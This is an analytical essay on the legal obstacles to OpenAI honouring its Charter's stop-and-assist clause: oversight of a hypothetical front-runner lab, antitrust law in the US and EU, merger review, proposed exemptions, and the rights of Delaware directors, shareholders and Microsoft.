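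Someone now has to check that Lab A is keeping its side of the agreement. Some of the arrangements for this may already exist. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. Those auditors will monitor model safety under an accord with the White House, so they would need new instructions, and Lab A's permission, to enforce a private agreement with OpenAI.

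A new standards body might be a better overseer. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch one, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays that report, adds that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. If it did not, it could confirm that Lab A's auditors were qualified but not that Lab A's AGI was safe.

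Any overseer would also run into arguments about secrecy. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information showing how dangerous a model is can overlap with what a laboratory regards as its most valuable secrets. This can lead to redactions, so OpenAI might receive a report with the crucial information removed.

In September, the inspectors learn that Lab A plans to release its AGI as soon as it is finished, without the promised testing. OpenAI calls its staff home, takes back its chips and cuts off access to its model, but it can't take back what Lab A has learned. OpenAI also isn't much of a competitive threat, because it has done no frontier training since March. Lab A is only weeks from finishing and may decide it can manage without OpenAI.

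OpenAI's threat to leave would therefore be weakest when OpenAI most needed it. Keeping a team and enough chips ready to resume training could make the threat more credible, but then OpenAI would not really have stopped. It would be safer to get the main protection before sending any help, for example by having Lab A give an outside body the power to block the release. Lab A has the most reason to agree in June, while it still wants the chips.

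Lab A could also stop qualifying without doing anything wrong. If Lab B overtook it, OpenAI would be helping a project that was no longer in the lead, and would have to decide whether the clause still applied. If Lab B had by then become careful enough to qualify, OpenAI would also have to decide whether it now owed its help to Lab B.

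## Would competition law allow it?

Competition law lets a company decide on its own to stop competing. If the company agrees with a rival to stop, that may be illegal, and in the United States it can be a crime. Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it couldn't assist a rival without some agreement between them.

### Acting alone and agreeing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. These all require at least two parties, so section 1 doesn't apply to a company acting alone. Section 2 does apply to single companies, but it prohibits monopolising, which a company doesn't do by giving up its customers.

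Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two ways courts decide which restraints are unreasonable. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means that a judge condemns them without studying their effects. A company whose agreement falls in this group usually loses. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

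A restraint is "naked" if the rivals only agree to compete less, and "ancillary" if it supports a genuine joint project that reasonably needs it. The textbook example of an ancillary restraint comes from the sale of a business, such as when a baker sells her shop and promises not to open another one across the street for three years. Without the promise, the buyer might pay for her customers and lose them a week later, so the promise makes the sale possible. If she instead kept the shop and took money from a competing baker to close at weekends, the restraint would be naked, because there would be no sale for it to support.

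If OpenAI simply promised a rival that it would end its frontier training, the promise would be a naked restraint, meaning one that isn't part of a wider collaboration. If OpenAI also put researchers and computers into a joint safety programme, its lawyers could call the promise ancillary, but they would have to show that it was necessary for the programme. That is difficult, because two companies can test a model together while both go on training new ones. Their best argument would be that a rival won't share its secrets with researchers who are about to return to a competitor. That would justify keeping those researchers off OpenAI's own frontier work for a while, but it would hardly justify ending the work altogether.

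Lawyers are nervous because the penalties are heavy. A company can be fined up to $100 million, an executive can go to prison for up to ten years, and anyone the agreement harmed can claim three times their losses. Prosecutors generally save criminal charges for agreements whose only purpose is to restrict competition, but lawyers also have doubts about much milder cooperation. According to Just Security, a law and policy publication, the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems.

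### Is safety a defence?

The most important precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, hasty work and leave the public with dangerous buildings and bridges.

The Court held that this argument was not a defence, so it didn't need to decide whether the argument was true. Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, on the assumption that rivalry improves quality and safety as well as price. Defendants can argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public. If they think their industry deserves an exception, they have to ask Congress for one.

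This is a serious problem for OpenAI's stated reason for the clause, which was that a late race would leave no time for safety precautions. The engineers had similarly argued that competition makes people cut corners, which endangers the public. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about AI safety cooperation. One expert quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm.

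Holland & Knight also points to a 1990 case, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*. Lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and said that better pay would mean better representation. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se anyway.

OpenAI could still argue that pooling two laboratories' skills would produce a safer model than either could build alone, and that customers want safer models. This argument treats safety as a feature of the product, so a safer model would be an ordinary benefit to competition. OpenAI could not argue that the world is better off with fewer laboratories racing to build AGI, although reducing their number is the purpose of the clause.

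No court has had to rule on a claim that competition might kill everyone. A judge who believed such a claim might look hard for a way around the precedents, but OpenAI's lawyers could not responsibly advise the company to count on that.

### Can OpenAI stop on its own?

The safest course under competition law is for OpenAI to announce that it is ending frontier training and then end it. This would not become an agreement just because a rival would benefit and might have expected it from the clause OpenAI published in 2018.

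The promise's condition creates a legal problem because most of the evidence about whether a rival meets it is inside the rival's laboratory. Suppose Lab A, a hypothetical front-runner, opens its files to OpenAI because it knows that OpenAI will stop competing if satisfied with them. A plaintiff's lawyer would call that an offer and an acceptance. The more thoroughly OpenAI checks that a rival qualifies, the harder it becomes to claim that it decided to stop on its own. OpenAI could instead rely on published evidence and on evaluators who share their findings with everyone, but it would then have less information for judging the rival.

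Public statements can also lead to lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal deal to slow AI development, largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for one and the heads of the other companies' AI work publicly agreed with him within the day. The subscribers say they will get less for their money if the products improve more slowly.

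Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but they object to the companies arranging the slowdown among themselves.

The case looks weak on the facts reported. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, because rivals often do similar things for their own reasons. Three executives endorsing a competitor's essay is some evidence of a shared attitude, but a court would want to know what each company had agreed to do. A written stop-and-assist agreement would supply the evidence this lawsuit seems to lack, since a ChatGPT subscriber could cite OpenAI's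 promise to a rival to stop improving the product.

### Safety work, joint ventures and licences

Sharing safety research and testing a rival's models carry the least legal risk of the kinds of help OpenAI could give. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful model for AI companies that want to share information about weaknesses, incidents and defences. It does not extend that reassurance to release dates, training budgets and the pace of new capabilities, which are competitive matters. Each company may slow its own models, but a coordinated slowdown is riskier.

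Some safety information is also commercially sensitive. If Lab A warns OpenAI that its new model can do months of research without supervision, it also reveals its most important product plan. An intermediary could reduce the problem by passing on the warning without the launch date.

Courts would probably judge a joint venture under the rule of reason, provided the two laboratories really combined their work to make something. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, says there are good economic reasons for antitrust policy to favour joint research before products reach the market, because companies can't capture all the benefits of basic discoveries. That reasoning applies fairly well to a shared laboratory for alignment research but poorly to the last stretch before AGI, because the companies also sell each new model.

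A licence that comes with a promise not to compete can break competition law. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two companies that ran courses for the bar exam had been competing in Georgia. One then agreed to stop competing there and gave the other an exclusive licence to use its materials in the state, in return for a share of the revenue. The other agreed not to compete in the rest of the country. The price of the course soon rose from $150 to over $400. The Supreme Court held the deal unlawful on its face, even though the licence was real.

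If OpenAI licensed its best model to Lab A and promised not to train any more, the comparison would be uncomfortable. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it was handing over the model to make AGI safer, not to share the profits of a monopoly, and their argument would be stronger if OpenAI took no royalties. But the simplest way to reduce the legal risk is to grant the licence without the promise. OpenAI could then decide separately to stop training, and would remain free to change its mind.

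### What about a full merger?

A merger is also an agreement, but it has its own statute, section 7 of the Clayton Act. This prohibits a company from acquiring another's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government has to show only that harm to competition is likely. Section 7 would also apply if a rival bought only OpenAI's research division or its data centres, because it covers assets as well as shares.

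Regulators may treat a deal as a merger even if the companies say it isn't one. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller AI developer, Inflection, and licensed its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that this was a merger it could review, but then cleared it. OpenAI could face a similar review if it lent Lab A most of its researchers along with a licence to its technology.

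Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a deal above a certain size ($126.4 million in 2025, adjusted each year) must also notify the FTC and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. If either agency has concerns, it can demand much more information, and the review often takes most of a year, which would be nearly half of the Charter's two-year window.

During the wait, the companies have to remain independent. In January 2025, three American oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because a buyer had taken control of its target too early and halted its new drilling. If OpenAI and Lab A were merging, the clause would require OpenAI to stop competing with Lab A, but merger law would forbid it to let Lab A impose this before the deal closed. A mutual standstill during the talks would be about the worst agreement they could sign, though both would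 want it. OpenAI could still pause its own training, but only if it made that decision independently.

Regulators start by measuring how concentrated the market is. They square each company's market share and add up the results to get the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which runs from nearly zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose four companies have 35%, 25%, 20% and 20% of a market. The squares are 1,225, 625, 400 and 400, so the index is 2,650. If the first two merge, their combined 60% share contributes 3,600 instead of 1,850, so the index rises by 1,750.

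| What happens (invented shares) | Shares afterwards | Index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35%, 25%, 20%, 20% | 2,650 | None |
| The two largest merge | 60%, 20%, 20% | 4,400 | +1,750 |
| The 25% company closes and its customers spread out in proportion | About 47%, 27%, 27% | 3,600 | +950 |

Under the Merger Guidelines of December 2023, which FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept in force when he took over in 2025, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. They presume the same if the merged company has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The example fails both tests by a wide margin. In a market like this one, the leader would trigger the presumption by buying a company with a share of just 2%.

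In the last row, the second-largest company closes. Customers lose a choice and the index rises by 950, far more than the 100 points that would count against a merger. But competition law doesn't cover the closure, because there is no merger to block and no agreement to challenge.

The companies could try to rebut the presumption, starting with the market shares. Nobody sells AGI yet, so regulators would have to decide whether to measure chatbot subscriptions, business sales, computing capacity or something else. A laboratory could be well ahead in research but have few customers. That might help OpenAI if it had a large business and Lab A had a small one, but a regulator who looked at the race to build AGI would see two of the very few companies that could win it.

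Arguing that the deal improves safety would help less, because the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) that wider social or economic benefits can't justify a merger that substantially lessens competition. The law makes an exception for companies about to fail, but a developer that could build AGI within a few years is unlikely to be one.

Federal officials can also choose not to sue, and a government that wanted a single American AGI project might allow the merger. State attorneys general and private parties could still sue, including competitors, as Musk has done over other conduct.

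### Hua and Belfield on the clause in Europe

The most detailed legal study of the clause, *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), examines whether it would breach Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the counterpart of section 1. Article 101 can apply to American companies that have customers in Europe or affect trade there, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

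They find two points at which the clause could break the law, one of them before any company stops competing. OpenAI's promise in the Charter is lawful if OpenAI made it alone, but if several companies reached an understanding that each would adopt such a clause, they could breach Article 101 even if none of them ever used it. Public announcements might be enough to breach it. In 2016 the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken the rules by announcing future price rises, although there was no sign of secret contact between them.

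Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to copy the clause. The advice is legally sound but unhelpful for safety, because a promise to give way is more useful when every laboratory has made it.

Competition law could also apply when OpenAI carries out the promise. Article 101 doesn't apply if OpenAI slows its research or moves its staff to safety work without coordinating with the leader, but it might if the two companies even exchange information about the timing or method. If they work together, regulators would probably treat the project as a research and development agreement, and some of those are automatically exempt. But for technologies that improve on existing ones, the exemption is available only if the partners' combined market share is no more than 25%, and the leader alone might exceed that. In 2023 the Commission replaced the rules Hua and Belfield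 used, but it kept the 25% limit.

Without the automatic exemption, the legal risk is greatest when each company could have built the technology alone, they start working together shortly before it is ready, and the remaining competitors are weak. OpenAI designed the clause for roughly that situation. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating as early as possible, but the Charter's example doesn't apply until a rival is within two years of success.

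Article 101(3) allows some agreements that restrict competition if the companies can prove four things:

- the agreement produces real benefits, such as a better product;
- consumers get a fair share of them;
- the agreement restricts competition no more than it has to;
- it doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

European law suits OpenAI's argument better than American law does, because a safer AI system could count as a better product. But OpenAI would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe, while regulators normally assume that competition makes products better. It would also have to explain why closer monitoring or audits wouldn't have been enough. The benefits must also reach the people who use the product. Saving humanity from a disaster would benefit them too, but the test was written for improvements like a car part that burns less fuel.

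Hua and Belfield suggest relying on cost savings as well as safety, because savings are much easier to prove. OpenAI could end up defending the promise, which it made for humanity's benefit, by showing that carrying it out would save money on computing.

The fourth condition creates what they call a catch-22. The agreement is more likely to be legal if plenty of strong competitors remain, but then it does less to calm the race. An agreement that ends the race probably breaks the law. They suggest slowing the race while leaving some viable competitors in it, which they think would probably happen anyway because some companies would ignore the clause. That prediction is realistic, but it implies that the clause can be fully lawful only if it partly fails to stop the race.

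The article's most useful suggestion is to move OpenAI's researchers from building more capable models to working on safety, rather than closing the laboratory. This would reduce the loss of competition and fit OpenAI's purpose in writing the clause. A merger would need a separate European review, which the article does not cover.

### How could OpenAI get permission?

American companies have had less official guidance than usual. For 24 years, the FTC and the Justice Department had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for deals they would not normally challenge. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts remained in the field. In a race between four laboratories, a partnership between two of them would have fallen outside this zone because only two others would have remained.

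The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had not issued one by mid-2026, according to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September, Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

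OpenAI could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it currently intended to sue. The process doesn't have to be slow. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the department promised answers within seven days for projects addressing the emergency. But a letter doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. The department also normally publishes the letters, so OpenAI would be revealing publicly that it thought a rival was about to build AGI, quite possibly before that rival had agreed to anything.

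The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection for a narrower set of projects. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government within 90 days, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, except where needed to protect secrets they bring to the venture. OpenAI and Lab A could use the act for a joint safety laboratory, but not for OpenAI's promise to stop its own work.

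Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing law that comes closest to fitting the clause. It lets the government bring competitors together in a "voluntary agreement" for national defence, and companies that keep to the agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Officials have to sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't achieve the same purpose.

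In principle, the government could use section 708 to let OpenAI suspend a training programme and send its chips to Lab A, but it would first have to believe that the race threatened national defence. Tom's Hardware reports that President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". His administration would therefore be unlikely to sponsor such a plan.

### The 2026 argument over an exemption

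In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to help with this problem by mediating talks between laboratories, or at least by granting a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Altman answered that American AI companies do not need a new law or an exemption to start giving the public confidence that they will act responsibly. He also wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements.

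According to the Free Press Journal's account of the statement, Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. He was enthusiastic about independent auditors and hoped that other laboratories would develop similar methods. He also said that by pacing he did "not mean 'stopping'", and that international coordination was where OpenAI would most clearly need the government's support.

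Altman's statement was sound within its limits. OpenAI can write a safety case, hire an auditor and delay its own model without asking a competitor. Shared standards require more legal caution, particularly if the laboratories agree that none of them will start a training run until it meets the standards. But his statement doesn't cover an agreement that one company will stop competing, so it is no reason to think that OpenAI could carry out the stop-and-assist clause without an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, similarly said only that OpenAI's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, Asianet Newsable reports.

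Competition officials from both parties were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the big laboratories would use it to keep smaller ones out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security doesn't need an exemption because it isn't illegal. Woodward offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and said that none had asked for a meeting as of 17 September.

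The industry complains that legal uncertainty does damage even when the cooperation would be legal. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, makes this case and quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Just Security reports that employees of leading developers say much the same off the record. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of meetings in Woodward's diary, unless the companies' lawyers thought that a meeting would only draw attention to them. The companies seem to have become bolder since. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

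Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also fear an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. That concern is reasonable for the clause in particular, since it would stop one of the few leading laboratories from competing and give its resources to another.

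Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance or business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that keep competitors out. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, so that companies wouldn't have to restrain themselves by agreement. If a public rule barred everyone from training a model above some limit, each company could slow down by obeying it.

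On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Banks's office (2026) described it as a narrow safe harbour for companies that share information about threats and coordinate their defences in good faith. The bill's text covers risks including foreign theft of American models, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control over critical infrastructure.

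It is unclear whether the bill would cover an agreement to stop. An unofficial summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, says it would let companies share information or agree to delay or limit AI. But the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office says market allocation and monopolization would stay illegal, and an agreement that one laboratory will leave the field to another looks a lot like market allocation. The companies would also have to give the Justice Department written notice before acting together, and would bear the burden of proving that they qualified.

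The bill's list of dangers doesn't include a careful, well-intentioned rival that is close to AGI, so OpenAI would have to tie its withdrawal to a specific threat. It might argue that continuing the race would make a loss of control more likely. That argument would be easier to make if both laboratories had seen warning signs in their own models than if OpenAI had only a forecast.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for this kind of exemption. It lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that disputes in Congress had held up a long-term renewal. Bloomberg reported in September that the Banks–Schiff bill had been added to the annual defence bill.

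The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but that it isn't yet clear what the new majorities will do about AI. To get the legal power to keep its promise, OpenAI would have to ask the new Congress for an exemption that covers stopping competing as well as sharing with a rival, and ask before it has a particular rival in mind.

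## Could investors and business partners block it?

Even if Congress let OpenAI stop competing and help a rival, Microsoft, other shareholders, lenders and the companies that rent computers to OpenAI could still object. Delaware law gives shareholders little power over directors who want to keep the promise. Lenders and suppliers are a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI would still owe them money after giving up much of the business it was relying on to pay them.

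### Whose interests must directors serve?

A director's duty depends on which of OpenAI's two boards is deciding, and on what.

| Who decides | What the directors must consider | Do shareholders' profits count? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation board | The mission and the public it serves | Only as a means to the mission |
| Company board, on most matters | Shareholders' money, the people the company affects, and the mission | Yes |
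| Company board, on safety and security issues | The mission alone | No |

The California Department of Justice's memorandum requires the Foundation's directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". If they believed that helping a rival would make AGI safer, any resulting fall in the value of the Foundation's shares would matter only because it left less money for charitable work.

Section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* ordinarily requires the company's directors to balance three interests. It doesn't set weights for them, so the board can favour the mission in one decision and profit in the next. Under the same section, directors don't owe anyone a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so the public can't sue them for neglecting it.

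On safety and security issues, the mission-only rule does not allow the mission to be weighed against shareholders' profits or "any other interest", which would include the interests of employees who might lose their jobs.

An investor could challenge the rule itself. Under section 365, the board "shall" balance the three interests, and the section contains no opt-out. According to the memorandum, the rule is consistent with section 141(a), a different part of Delaware law that lets a company's certificate change how its board manages the business. The investor would argue that this general power can't override a specific duty. OpenAI could answer that section 365 requires balance in running the company as a whole, not in every decision, and that shareholders accepted the rule when they took shares in a company whose certificate contains it. OpenAI would probably win, partly because Delaware's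 attorney general insisted on the rule, but there is no known ruling on the point.

### Is helping a rival a safety decision?

OpenAI wrote the clause because it feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so a decision about whether to keep racing is a decision about safety. Investors would reply that giving up the company's main business is clearly a commercial decision. But safety decisions often cost money. The rule plainly covers halting a release, which could cost OpenAI billions. If a large enough cost turned a safety issue into a commercial one, the rule would fail when it was most needed.

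The rule also covers "all actions and decisions" that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role, so the committee could bring the question under it. If the committee halted a release because the race had become too dangerous, its members could consider only the mission, and the same limit would apply to the company's board when it dealt with the matter.

Other wording in the same paragraph helps the investors. The rule covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and it is arguably a different enterprise's issue whether Lab A, the hypothetical front-runner, has time to test its own AGI. The memorandum describes the committee's job as overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", which sounds like how OpenAI builds its models, not whether it should keep competing.

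Treating anything that affects the race as a safety issue would also leave almost nothing for the balancing duty, because fundraising, hiring and buying chips all affect the race. The attorneys general are unlikely to have meant that. Not For Private Gain, which wanted a broad rule, regretted that the actual one didn't explicitly cover lobbying.

The most defensible approach is to split the decision. The mission-only rule should cover ending frontier training, because that concerns OpenAI's own model development, and sending model weights to another company, because that is a security matter. How many chips to lend, at what price and for how long looks much more like a business decision. A careful board could decide under the mission-only rule whether to stop and what help the mission requires, then negotiate the price under its ordinary duty.

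This classification matters most when directors don't want to help. Under the balancing duty, either helping the rival or refusing is probably lawful. Under the mission-only rule, directors who believed helping would make AGI safer but refused because of the share price would violate the company's certificate. Directors could still refuse if they honestly believed humanity was better off with OpenAI still competing.

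### Could shareholders sue?

A recent dispute at a much smaller company suggests that investors and business partners could block OpenAI from carrying out its promise, but would struggle to do so. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, ran short of cash in January 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in a deal that would also let them swap nearly $109 million of debt for shares at a little over $2 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The lenders' stake would rise from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%. Shareholders who owned more than half the stock wrote to the board asking for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

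Some shareholders sued the committee. A judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in July 2026 (Cook, 2026, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*).

When control of an ordinary Delaware company is for sale, its directors must seek the best price they reasonably can. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because the law requires them to weigh other interests too. If Lab A offered $600 billion for OpenAI and a careless competitor offered $800 billion, OpenAI's board could take the lower offer for the sake of safety, a choice that would put an ordinary board in serious legal trouble.

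The rest of the ruling depends on a safe harbour in section 365. Directors satisfy their duties to shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Shareholders have to allege facts showing that the directors failed one of these tests, and MPower's shareholders couldn't. Their complaint that the committee hadn't searched hard enough for a better deal concerned only their own financial interest, which was one of three interests the directors had to weigh.

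OpenAI's directors could keep a good record to show that their decision was informed. They would want it to include independent forecasts, a valuation of what OpenAI was giving up, and a written analysis of how the public would gain. The weak point is the rival's secrecy, since the directors might be giving away a great deal based on evidence they had only partly seen.

Showing that the directors were disinterested would be harder. MPower's shareholders conceded that the committee was independent, and the directors nominated by one of the lenders stayed out of an earlier vote. OpenAI's investors would not concede independence. They would say that a director who also sits on the Foundation's board serves another organisation whose mission the deal is meant to advance, and nearly all the company's directors sit on both boards. To form a committee with no such ties, OpenAI would probably need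 new directors, and investors would point out that the Foundation had picked those too. Owning OpenAI shares, however, doesn't by itself disqualify a director under section 365.

Cook compared the last test to the old rule against corporate waste. To break that rule, a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower passed easily, because it got cash it badly needed. Giving a competitor free computing capacity comes closer to failing than almost anything an ordinary board would consider. OpenAI could say that it got a better chance of AGI going well, which is what it exists to pursue as a public benefit corporation. A judge might accept that, but OpenAI would be safer if it also received something with a market value, such as a fee or shares in the rival.

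This conflicts with the advice a competition lawyer would give. If OpenAI agreed to leave the market and took a share of the rival's revenue, the deal would look like the one the Supreme Court condemned in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia*. If OpenAI took nothing, the deal would look less like that one, but the waste claim would be stronger. The best way to deal with both problems is probably for OpenAI to charge the rival a fixed fee for computing capacity at the market rate, without agreeing to stop training.

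OpenAI's investors would also have more lawyers than MPower's shareholders did, and perhaps better ones. MPower's shareholders admitted that they had no evidence of gross negligence, and they never used their right to demand the company's records. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that Cook left open whether courts should examine a sale of control more closely than other decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court could also disagree with him.

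Even a successful suit might come too late. The MPower shareholders sued in August 2025, more than four months after the deal was signed. The judge declined to hurry the case, and it took almost a year to end. Investors who wanted to stop OpenAI would need a court order before it handed anything over. They would have little hope of collecting damages from the directors afterwards. Most companies' certificates protect directors from paying damages for anything less serious than bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance the interests properly counts as neither, unless there was a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise.

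Small investors can't bring a balancing claim while OpenAI is private. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Microsoft could sue alone, and a few large funds could sue together.

### Could they outvote the board?

The ownership figures from October 2025 are out of date. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. If all of the $122 billion bought new shares and no existing shareholders took part, the new investors own about a seventh of the company and each earlier shareholder's percentage has shrunk by about a seventh.

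| Holder | October 2025 | After March 2026 (estimate) | Value at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26% | 22% | $190 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% | $197 billion |
| Employees and other earlier investors | 47% | 40% | $343 billion |
| New investors | None | 14% | $122 billion |

These estimates are rough because some older holders may have bought more shares and OpenAI pays employees partly in stock. But they are consistent with Not For Private Gain's September figure of close to $200 billion for the Foundation's holding. An undiluted 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion.

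A merger normally needs a majority of all the shares. If the Foundation voted for it and Microsoft voted against, it would need just over half of the remaining shares to pass. Employees would have a lot of influence, and they might be more sympathetic than a fund that had bought in at a valuation of $852 billion. Private investors also often negotiate vetoes, and OpenAI has not published all its agreements with its investors.

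Shareholders who lost the vote might still make a merger unaffordable. Delaware law often lets shareholders who object to a private company's merger demand cash for their shares at a value set by a court, unless they have waived that right. The court would ignore the merger's effect on that value, so it would value OpenAI as if it were still competing. If holders of a fifth of the shares demanded cash and the court used the March valuation, OpenAI and its partner would have to pay them $170 billion.

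Section 363 prohibits a nonprofit without shareholders from merging with a public benefit corporation. If the qualifying project were a nonprofit laboratory, as OpenAI was in 2018, OpenAI could not merge with it and would have to help it in some other way.

Shareholders also vote on a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Delaware courts ask whether the assets are vital to the business and whether selling them would change what the company is. Selling OpenAI's entire research division might require a vote, but selling one data centre wouldn't. The Foundation must approve any sale of material assets, which is a broader category, so OpenAI could make some fairly large sales with the Foundation's approval and no shareholder vote.

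Most of the help OpenAI might give needs no shareholder vote. The board could end a training run, lend researchers, test the rival's models or license OpenAI's models to the rival. If the board wanted to avoid a fight with shareholders, it would choose these options over a merger.

The shareholders' remaining option is to remove directors, which takes two-thirds of the votes. If the Foundation's stake has fallen to 22% and it voted against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 86% of the remaining shares, down from 90% at the restructuring. They would still need Microsoft's votes to reach that. Even if they had enough votes, the one-third limit would let them remove only three directors from a board of nine in 12 months.

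The Foundation would then choose the replacements, since only it can appoint directors. It could appoint three people who agreed with those the shareholders had removed. So the shareholders could put pressure on directors who kept the promise, and perhaps frighten some of them, but they couldn't install a board that would break it.

### What could Microsoft stop?

Microsoft lost its clearest contractual objection in April 2026, when its rights to OpenAI's technology stopped being exclusive. Exclusivity could have prevented OpenAI from licensing a model to Lab A. Under the newer terms that Willison quotes, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

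That licence would still complicate a handover. If OpenAI stopped building new models, Microsoft could keep using the existing ones to compete with Lab A. Microsoft might also have a right to use any model the two laboratories built together, if it counted as OpenAI's technology. Lab A's lawyers would probably insist on keeping OpenAI's researchers away from Lab A's code until Microsoft had given up any claim, which would make the researchers much less useful.

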